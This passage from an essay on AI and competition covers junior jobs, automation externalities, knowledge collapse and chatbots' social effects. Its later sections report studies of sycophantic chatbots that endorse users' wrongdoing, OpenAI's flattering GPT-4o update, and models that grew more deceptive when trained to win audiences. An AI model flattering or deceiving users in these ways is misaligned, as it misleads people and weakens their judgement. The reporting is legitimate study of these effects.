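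Singh, Ghosh and Dai make the strong assumption that everyone at a given skill level earns the same wage, although they report that their main results hold in numerical tests where firms can also offer bonuses. A more serious difficulty for beginners is that workers in the model know what each job will teach them, while a graduate choosing between two law firms may hear only that both offer excellent training.

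### Are junior jobs disappearing?

Several studies have found that young people's employment is falling in jobs where AI can do much of the work. In the best known, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found, according to Ide, that employment fell by about 13% among early-career workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 16%, possibly from a different version of the study. It also describes a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who used the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms and found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted generative AI.

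Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment also fell in Denmark. But Friebel and colleagues note that Danish firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks rather than cutting staff. If so, job cuts at those firms cannot explain much of the decline.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, collect other results that do not fit a simple story of AI replacing beginners:

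- Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs that people can do from home. Taking this into account weakens the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely.
- Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates.
- In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that employment of people aged 20 to 29 was somewhat lower where exposure to AI was higher, but the difference could be due to chance. They regard the recession as the main cause of the decline.
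- Ando and colleagues studied online job advertisements in 110 economies. Advertisements in exposed occupations fell relative to others after the release of ChatGPT, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

These studies do not all measure the same thing. Unemployment figures do not capture a graduate who takes a job in a café instead of a law firm, and data on online job advertisements can miss a firm that stops recruiting at universities. The American evidence that young people are losing ground in occupations exposed to AI is fairly strong, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

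In their own experiment in mid-2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI rather than hire a beginner. Managers who read about tasks that needed judgement were less willing to use AI than those who read about standardised tasks, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Stated plans are weak evidence of what firms will do, but these suggest that AI is most likely to take over the simple tasks on which people traditionally start.

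### Fewer juniors without underinvestment

A fall in junior jobs, even one caused by AI, would not prove that firms train too little. In Friebel and colleagues' model, firms stop hiring juniors for a time even though they look ahead. An industry with 100 senior lawyers and 50 juniors can illustrate this. A senior does twice as much work as a junior, and each year one senior in ten leaves and one junior in five becomes a senior. AI then makes everyone 25% more productive, while the amount of work stays the same.

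| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 82.5 | 80 |
| Juniors | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

In the first year the seniors can do all the work, so firms employ no juniors. As seniors leave, junior hiring resumes, and in the long run there is again one junior for every two seniors. Anyone who measured only the first year would wrongly conclude that the profession was dying out. People who wanted to start their careers that year still suffer a real loss, although neither poaching nor short-sightedness contributed to it. Friebel and colleagues call these people a "lost cohort".

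The industry needs fewer lawyers, so the long-run fall in juniors from 50 to 40 is not underinvestment either. If AI instead helped juniors qualify faster, the industry would need fewer juniors per senior, and junior hiring would fall further without any shortage of skill.

Society underinvests in training when some training does not happen even though its total benefit to everyone would exceed its cost. One sign of this would be graduates who would gladly accept less pay for more teaching but cannot find or afford such a job. Another would be a grant scheme that produced lawyers whose extra output was worth more than the grants.

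### Levies, residencies and taxes

The right remedy depends on why the training is not happening. If trainees cannot afford to pay for it, they may need only a loan. Kellogg Insight mentions government loans and grants, as well as contracts under which trainees work for lower pay for a period after they qualify. Such a contract lets the firm recover its costs before a rival can hire the trainee, but it also ties trainees to an employer who may teach badly. A loan leaves them in debt if AI later makes the skill worthless.

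A training levy deals with poaching more directly. Every employer pays a percentage of its wage bill into a fund, and those that train get money back, so a firm that only hires other firms' trainees still helps pay for their training. At a firm with 100 lawyers who earn £80,000 on average, a 1% levy raises £80,000 a year. If a trainee costs the firm £10,000 more than they produce, as in the earlier example, this would cover the loss on two trainees and pay them £30,000 each. If the firm needs five new lawyers a year, the levy has to be 2.5%.

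The main weakness of a levy is that the fund must decide what counts as training. Some of the money will go to firms that would have trained people anyway, and some to courses that are easy to document and teach little. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which Garicano recommends as a model, refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Certification helps prevent abuse and lets trainees show other employers what they can do. But if Acemoglu and Pischke are right, it also reduces what firms will spend on training without a subsidy, because a firm benefits when its rivals don't know what its workers can do.

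Another option is to fund posts like hospital residencies, where beginners work under supervision for a fixed period. Funding guarantees beginners jobs, but not practice. Ide cites the researcher Matthew Beane's work on surgery, where senior surgeons increasingly operate with robots and residents get less hands-on experience. A chief of surgery told Beane that most new surgeons "haven't had any experience doing it". Residencies would therefore need rules about the work beginners do. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists some that institutions already use, such as a minimum number of cases handled without AI, or a requirement to commit to a judgement before consulting AI. For law, a funder could require a hundred contracts drafted by hand and corrected by a partner. Funded posts with such rules are probably the most promising remedy for beginners, because they pay for practice that beginners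 would otherwise miss, but they would be expensive and clients would wait longer for their contracts.

Ide also suggests taxing entry-level automation. In the version of the model where novices and machines share the work and knowledge keeps growing, the number of tasks novices do equals the cost of machines divided by a measure of how costly novices are to supervise. A tax that made machines 10% more expensive would therefore give novices 10% more work. A tool that caught novices' mistakes and made novices 9% cheaper to supervise would have the same effect, but it would lower the cost of production, which the tax would raise.

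A tax would also discourage firms from automating tasks that teach nobody anything, such as numbering the pages of a court bundle. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a blanket tax on the technology could backfire by discouraging managers from using AI to create new work for beginners. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. To apply this to a law firm, the tax office would have to know, each time a partner used the drafting tool, whether the partner was replacing an associate or developing a service that would employ one.

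## Does having more competitors make the harm worse?

An impatient manager can erode skills even without rivals, but poaching requires at least one rival. Changing only the number of firms would show what competition itself adds. The model of layoffs by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allows this, although the loss its firms share is customers' spending rather than skill.

### One firm, two firms, ten firms

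In the model, N identical firms sell the same product at one price. At first people do all the tasks, and each firm then chooses a, the share of its tasks to give to AI. The other symbols, with the paper's illustrative values, are:

- **w**, the wage for a task, is 1.
- **c**, the cost of having AI do a task, is 0.3.
- **s**, the saving from automating a task, is w − c, or 0.7.
- **λ**, the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product, is 0.5.
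- **η**, the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace, is 0.3.
- **ℓ**, the spending the industry loses when a firm automates a task, is λ(1 − η)w, or 0.35.
- **k**, which measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, is 1.

The firms share customers' spending equally. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, a firm's profit per task changes by

sa − ka²/2 − ℓ × (the average of all firms' a).

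A firm's own choice makes up only 1/N of that average. If it automates slightly more, it gains s − ka per extra task and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops when these are equal:

s − ka = ℓ/N, which gives a = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

This is the formula given earlier. It does not depend on rivals' choices, so automating this much is a dominant strategy. Setting N to 1 gives the level that maximises joint profit, and the excess due to competition is again ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

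| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per task, as a share of the wage | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% | 46.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 49% |

Ten competing firms automate nearly twice as much as would be best for them as a group. Workers lose almost twice as much income as they would with a single firm, and the owners keep less than a fifth of the gain.

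Going from one firm to two raises excess automation by 17.5 percentage points, and all further rivals together could add at most another 17.5. An eleventh firm would therefore do little further harm in an industry that already has ten. When firms' products differ, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the loss that a firm ignores to depend on its rivals' share of the market. A dominant firm with fifty small rivals might then automate less than we would expect from the number of firms alone.

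Competition can also determine whether firms automate at all. If AI cost 0.8 per task, a single firm would automate nothing, because it would save 0.2 on each task and lose 0.35 in sales. Two firms would automate 2.5% of their tasks, and ten would automate 16.5%. But if AI cost 0.3 and were very easy to adopt (k of 0.35 or less), even a single firm would automate everything. Competition would then make no difference, although workers would be worse off than in any row of the table.

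The effect reverses if laid-off workers find better-paid jobs. Suppose they earn 20% more than before, so that η is 1.2 and ℓ is −0.1. A single firm would automate 80% of its tasks, while ten competing firms would each automate 71%, because each would collect a tenth of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think such a rise in pay is unlikely, since workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

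### Why five of the six policies fall short

The paper compares six policies by whether they reduce automation to the level that maximises joint profit. The table applies the paper's formulas to ten firms, whose automation exceeds that level by 31.5 points if nobody intervenes.

| Policy | Excess that remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 31.5 points | People receive the same payment whether or not a firm automates |
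| Tax on profits | 31.5 points | The tax takes the same fraction of profit whatever a firm chooses, so its best choice stays the same |
| Giving workers all the profits | 28.6 points | Workers spend only half the money on the industry's product, and much of that goes to rivals |
| Agreement among four of the ten firms | 27.3 points on average | The four cut automation to 56%, but the other six stay at 66.5% |
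| Retraining that replaces 60% of lost wages instead of 30% | 18 points | Laid-off workers still spend less than before |
| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | None | Each firm pays for the sales that its rivals lose |

Only a Pigouvian tax closes the gap completely, but retraining removes more than 40% of it. A basic income raises living standards but does not change what firms do.

An agreement among all ten firms would also close the gap, but non-binding promises fail for the reason given earlier. Retaliation would come late because investments in AI are hard to undo. A firm's own workers cannot close the gap by bargaining for severance pay, since much of the uncounted loss falls on the owners of other firms.

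The tax would also be difficult to enforce, because the government would have to measure how many tasks each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad. If AI also raises output, the tax rate must be higher, because each firm then automates partly to take sales from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. But the government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce ℓ and therefore the tax needed.

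In this model, a subsidy of 0.315 for each task that a person still does would give firms the same incentive as the automation tax, though taxpayers would have to fund it. If AI became so cheap that automating everything maximised joint profit, an automation tax would have nothing to correct. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax profits to fund a basic income.

### Does the spending really disappear?

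All of this assumes that the industry loses the spending for good. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht disputes a similar assumption in a Citrini Research essay that imagined an AI-driven slump. When income moves from workers to the owners of capital, the owners spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment. Albrecht points to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large cloud companies are spending on data centres.

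Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept much of this. If owners save more than workers did, interest rates should fall until somebody borrows and spends the extra savings. Another industry then gains what this one loses, and the case for the tax disappears. They argue that the loss is not offset when interest rates are already near zero, or when laid-off workers cannot borrow against future earnings.

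Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. Firms that automate reduce one another's sales, which may cause a slump if nobody responds. A central bank that keeps the economy at full employment turns the slump into a boom, but it may have to accept higher inflation at first and may later be unable to cut interest rates far enough. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce inflation and support workers' spending.

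The layoff trap is thus a risk under particular conditions. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that its distinctive sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this to happen.

### From shared customers to shared skills

The formula would also apply to skills if employers hired at random from one pool of trained people. A law firm that stopped training would then bear only 1/N of the resulting shortage. But firms usually keep some of the people they train. As an invented example, suppose a firm keeps 60% of the benefit of its training and the other 40% is spread evenly over all N employers, including itself. With two employers, the firm ignores 20% of the loss when it stops training. With ten it ignores 36%, and however many employers there are, it ignores less than 40%. For lost spending, the share ignored is 50% with two firms, 90%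 with ten and nearly 100% with very many.

N should be the number of employers who want the skill, which may differ from the number of firms competing for the same customers. A law firm with no competitor for its clients can still lose associates to banks and government departments. A mine in a remote town may have many rivals for customers but be the only local employer of the people it trains.

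Workers can also bargain for training, but they can't protect an industry's sales in the same way. Associates who can afford it may accept lower pay in return for training, and firms may compete for staff by teaching them more. More employers could therefore lead to more training or less. In the layoff model, by contrast, more firms always make the excess larger, as long as laid-off workers lose income and some tasks are still worth leaving to people.

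### Losing shared knowledge without competing firms

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a shared loss that does not require competing firms. In their model, a good decision takes both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand shares and bonds as well as their own plans and tolerance for risk. Studying teaches both, and a little of the general knowledge each person gains reaches everyone else.

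Once AI offers accurate personal advice, people study less, because they studied mainly to make their own decisions and don't consider that their studying also adds a little to general knowledge. General knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. As it shrinks, studying becomes less rewarding, so people study even less.

Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia pages for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. However, fewer questions need not mean less knowledge if many of the missing questions would have repeated earlier ones.

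Knowledge can collapse entirely if people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI's advice is accurate enough. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. General knowledge lies between 0 and 1 and fades by 10% a year, and if people study they add 0.1 a year. Each person who studies loses 0.3 in time and trouble, and gains a benefit equal to the level of general knowledge multiplied by the share of personal decisions that AI would get wrong.

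Without AI, studying is worthwhile if general knowledge is above 0.3, and knowledge then rises towards 1. If AI gets half of the decisions right, the threshold rises to 0.6, so a community that starts at 0.5 stops studying and loses its knowledge. If AI gets 80% right, the threshold is 1.5, which no community can reach, so every community loses its knowledge, whatever level it starts at.

In the full model, people's welfare generally rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest deliberately making the advice less accurate. A regulator would first suppress the advice completely so that people rebuilt general knowledge, then cap its accuracy at the best level for the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn would help at any level of accuracy. Competition could still obstruct efforts to reduce accuracy, because a company that acted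 alone would lose customers to a more accurate rival.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone alike and so leaves out older experts, who mainly preserve and correct knowledge for the sake of their apprentices or their reputations. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who some anthropologists think lengthened human lives by helping to raise children. Better AI advice does not remove these experts' reasons to contribute, so general knowledge never falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that it never falls to zero when AI generates some new knowledge.

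This reply rules out total collapse but not a severe decline. In the simplified version, experts who add 0.02 a year would stop knowledge from falling below 0.2, which is too low to make studying worthwhile for anyone else. If AI gets half the decisions right, the experts would have to add more than 0.06 a year before other people started studying again. Experts also begin as novices, so a generation that studies less will produce fewer experts.

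### The monopoly test

One way to tell whether competition causes a harm is to ask whether the harm would disappear if all the competitors merged into one firm with the same managers, technology and customers. The merged firm would have a financial reason to avoid losses that return to it, for example through lower sales or a shortage of staff, but not losses that stay with workers, users or the public.

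In the layoff model, merging all ten firms would remove the 31.5-point excess, but not the further 17.5 points that the planner described earlier would cut for the workers' sake.

| Harm | Would it remain with one firm? |
|---|---|
| Layoffs reduce rivals' sales | No, because all the lost sales are now the firm's own |
| Other employers hire away trained staff | No, if the firm is also the only employer |
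| A manager leaves before the loss of skill shows | Yes |
| Workers lose a skill they valued outside work | Yes |
| Homework software gives pupils answers and they learn less | Yes, unless schools or parents notice and pay less for it |
| People contribute less to general knowledge | Mostly, because each person still ignores their effect on others |

The test identifies a cause, but it doesn't justify mergers. A monopolist could charge its customers more, and its associates could no longer leave for a firm that trained them better. Real monopolies are also an imperfect guide to the imagined one, because they may sell less at a higher price and so train fewer people for a reason unrelated to AI. The layoff model avoids this problem by fixing how much each firm produces.

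### Does competition make people behave worse?

The managers in the layoff model care only about profit. Shleifer supposes that owners also value ethical conduct, but that they give up less money for it when they are poorer, just as they spend less on most things. When rivals cut costs by dubious means, prices fall, which reduces an honest owner's income. A managing partner who earns £1 million may be willing to give up £50,000 to keep associates drafting by hand, but one who earns £150,000 may not.

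Shleifer's argument implies that competition spreads practices that lower a firm's costs. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its taxes can undercut honest rivals, who must then pay bribes or lose business. A bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to only raises its costs, so the firm has reason to report the official. The argument also implies that protests should work better against Nike, which profits from its name, than against a firm with no profit to spare.

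Basu's *When Competition Corrupts* models a market in which corrupt firms have lower costs. In the model, honest firms cannot survive once competition is strong enough. Both arguments are theoretical, and the earlier result by Dewatripont and Tirole shows that thinner margins can offset the pressure when prices move freely.

In experiments, competition has a small average effect on moral behaviour. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to design their own tests of this effect, then ran all the tests online with 18,123 people. They randomly assigned each person to a design and to its competitive or non-competitive version. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and the competitive version paid a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, some people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen,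 and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.085 standard deviations (margin of error 0.022 to 0.147), enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Eight designs gave at least suggestive evidence of worse behaviour, two of better behaviour, and the other 35 showed no clear difference. The half of the designs that other teams rated most highly gave no clear evidence of an average effect.

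The results varied across study designs much more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment on this question is therefore weak evidence, whatever its result.

These experiments compared competition with no competition, so they cannot show whether ten rivals are worse than two. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums, and none risked losing a business, the pressure that matters in Shleifer's argument. The results count against the idea that competing makes people much less moral, but not against the layoff model, in which firms automate too much without any change in their managers' values.

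In a further analysis of its data, one of the teams found that only the losers of a number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations (The Conversation, 2023). The finding was exploratory and had not yet been replicated. If it holds up, the firms most likely to cut corners on training would be those losing clients, which can happen even in a market with only two firms.

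## Pressure on users: schoolwork, companion chatbots and the contest for attention

Competition over AI also affects people outside work. Parents may pay for AI because their children's classmates use it, and AI companies compete for users' time and trust. Parents could compete this way even if one company supplied all the AI, so the two kinds of competition need separate evidence.

### Parents who buy AI and would rather ban it

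In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues measured how much parents would pay for AI when other people's children use it. Their two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI.

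Parents had a financial reason to answer honestly. For one parent in every hundred, the researchers drew a random cash bonus. The parent got the subscription if their stated amount was higher than the bonus, and the cash if it was not. A parent who valued the subscription at $25 but said $15 might therefore end up with $20 in cash, which they wanted less.

In the first experiment, parents offered $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. The average offer rose from about $17 when 20% used AI to about $28 when 80% did, an increase of more than 60%.

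The researchers told all these parents that AI improves writing and language work while people are using it. They also told a random half about a result from the Turkish school, where pupils who learned with AI later scored nearly 20% lower without it. The average parent had expected AI to improve cognitive skills, but after the warning expected it to harm them. The warning lowered the average offer by only 36 cents, well within the margin of error, but it raised the share of parents who would prefer no student to use AI, from 44% to 57%.

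Of the 993 parents in that experiment, 458 said they would prefer that no student use AI but let their own child use it. When the researchers asked why, about 20% of this group said children without AI would fall behind, the most common type of answer. Others said they limited their child's use, could not control it or allowed it only outside schoolwork, so fear of falling behind explains only part of the contradiction.

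Parents might also offer more because other people's use suggests that the product is good. To check, the researchers told some parents in another American group that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI, and told others that 80% did. The higher figure did not significantly change how parents rated the product or whether they favoured a ban. This makes social pressure the more likely explanation.

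The finding that warnings do not reduce demand is less secure, because it depends on what else parents hear. When the second experiment left out the message about AI's benefits, the warning cut the average offer by about $4, or 19%, and made parents respond less to what other teenagers were doing. Parents usually hear about benefits as well as risks, so the first experiment may be closer to real life.

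The payments also gave parents little reason to think hard about the low rates of use. Only the case closest to the real rate counted, and in nearly every region more than 70% of teenagers already used AI, so the 20% case was almost hypothetical. Parents did, however, think each case reasonably likely. They also answered all four questions together, which may have encouraged them to give different amounts. The parents came from an online research site, and half of those who started failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue.

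### Does a child without AI fall behind?

The experiment shows that many parents believe P3, the premise that whoever holds back alone loses ground, but not that P3 is true. Whether a pupil loses ground depends partly on how schools award marks. If the Turkish school's practice sessions are treated as homework, its scores imply that an unrestricted chatbot would raise a pupil's overall mark only if homework counted for more than about 28% of it. A school could remove the advantage by giving more weight to supervised exams, and parents who knew this would have less reason to keep up.

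Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but some of their evidence fits a stag hunt better. In a survey of 200 parents, most said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did. In a prisoner's dilemma, those parents would still want it. However, parents in the main experiment still offered about $17 when few teenagers used AI, and many chatbots are free. Both kinds of parent probably exist. Those in a stag hunt might need only an agreement within the class, while the others would need a rule that the school enforced.

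Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed school principals across the United States and found that policies, teacher training and guidance for students had lagged behind the use of AI. It is also unclear whether most parents want a ban. According to Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% of parents in a national survey wanted schools to include material on responsible AI use in all classes. A parent could prefer a world without student AI and still want schools to teach it well, given that it exists.

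### The social media trap

The evidence that people buy things they wish did not exist is stronger for social media. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 American college students put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. As with the parents, their answers could have real financial consequences. The table gives the averages.

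| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| A user quits, and other participants on campus are asked to quit too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, as valued by users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus quit, as valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

TikTok's users would, on average, pay to be rid of it if everyone else lost it too (third row), although the top row alone suggests that it is worth $55 a month to them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each new user leaves non-users a little worse off, because they miss more of what their friends see, and eventually even people who dislike the platform join.

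The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on its existence, so most would not pay to remove it. For TikTok the figure was 60%, but when the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. The students were also not representative of the public. Still, only 5% of respondents wanted a world without the Maps app, so they were not just objecting to technology in general.

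The harm in this trap comes from the way users affect one another, so it doesn't depend on competition between platforms. If TikTok and Instagram merged, a student who quit alone would still miss the same posts, and the merged company could profit from the harm at least as easily.

Chatbots might create a similar trap, but existing estimates of their value cannot show whether they do. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026, and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. These figures are good evidence that some people find chatbots very useful. But like the top row of the social media table, they measure what people would want for giving up the product themselves. An associate whose rivals all use AI might demand a large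 sum to stop using it and still wish that nobody had it.

### Do chatbots weaken social capacities?

For P1 to hold here, chatbots would have to give people something they want now and later leave them less able to form relationships or handle disagreement. Most studies measure something slightly different, such as loneliness or time spent with others, and someone can be lonely without having lost any social ability.

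The largest early trial came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for differences at the start.

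That comparison was not randomised, because people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose friends had moved away might both talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused either change.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided both problems by taking AI away. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main assistants with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Their general wellbeing, mood and working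 time did not clearly change.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said that without it they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If this explains the result, a chatbot can reduce social contact by being useful, even if its maker has done nothing to hold users' attention.

In the one-day group, 74% of people completed the final survey, compared with 86% in the two-week group. The two-week group also stood to earn an $80 bonus, against $5.71 for the others, and everyone knew what they had given up. Adjusting for the dropouts gave similar results, but the bonuses and participants' knowledge could still have affected them. If people start seeing more of each other within two weeks of stopping, they have probably lost the habit of socialising rather than the ability. The harm would then last only as long as the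 use, though for many people that could be years.

Companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, have produced mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but chatbot users were less lonely than that group on most days. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika, a popular companion, with word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people took part for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

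Longer use looks worse for users, but the evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept using it heavily spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. As in the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness or some other trouble might have caused the heavy use. The 63% who did not answer the second survey may also differ from those who did.

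These results fit a pattern of early gain followed by later loss, but they do not establish it. The randomised trials of companion chatbots lasted at most three weeks, and the year-long study was not randomised. It would help to run a trial like Zhao and colleagues' with people who rely on companions, though it might be unwise to cut off a person's access to a chatbot that is their main source of support.

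### What flattery does to a quarrel

The most direct evidence on handling disagreement concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a web forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

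In one of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Afterwards, those with a flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, than those whose chatbot disapproved. They also rated their chatbot's answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

The comparison between approval and disapproval probably makes flattery look worse than it is, because part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot talking people into apologising. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one instead. Among 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams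 measured different things, so their results do not directly conflict, but the harm from a single conversation is less certain than Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people, but by the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of P1 than a link between loneliness and heavy use, because the researchers decided who used which chatbot. It is still unknown whether people become worse at handling disagreement over months or years.

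### GPT-4o and the reward for pleasing users

If users prefer flattery, companies have a reason to supply it. OpenAI did so by accident in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users so extravagantly that many posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

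A monopolist could have made the same mistake, because training a chatbot on users' approval may teach it to flatter them. Competition could still have contributed, by pushing OpenAI to release updates quickly or to trust users' ratings over its testers' doubts. OpenAI's account does not establish whether it did, because that depends on whether the company would have waited if its users had nowhere else to go.

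The withdrawal also counts against a simple version of P4, because reputational pressure worked within days. It worked because the flattery was too crude to miss. Cheng and colleagues found a milder form in models from across the industry. They argue that market forces are unlikely to remove it because it keeps users coming back, but they did not test this. Similar behaviour across companies could come from competition or from similar training methods.

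*Moloch's Bargain* (2025), by Batu El and James Zou, studies the incentive more directly. They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so false posts can still be a minority even after nearly tripling.

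The experiment shows that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, even when its instructions are to tell the truth. It shows much less about competition, because El and Zou did not compare a market with many sellers to one with a single seller, and a monopolist also wants to sell more. The election results come closer to a true race, since one candidate's gain in votes is another's loss. But the voters were language models too, and real voters might see through claims that simulated ones accept.

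### Character.AI from lawsuit to bankruptcy

Companies that make companion chatbots depend more on users' time. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, became one of the best-known companion services.

Character.AI's origins give some support to the race argument. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google, and Shazeer has said that large companies saw too much risk to their brands in launching anything fun. If he is right, Google held back to protect its reputation, and a new company with less to lose went ahead. If newcomers had been unable to enter the market, such a product might have arrived later or with more safeguards. But this is a founder's account of his own decision, and Google may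 have had other reasons for caution.

The harm does not clearly depend on competition. A company that earns more when people talk for longer has a reason to make its characters hard to leave, even if it has no rivals. Under the monopoly test, competition may explain when the product appeared, but not why its maker wanted long conversations.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. Other families also sued. In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

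Officials from most American states objected to Character.AI's sale of its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to a court's approval. The service is to continue, and users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

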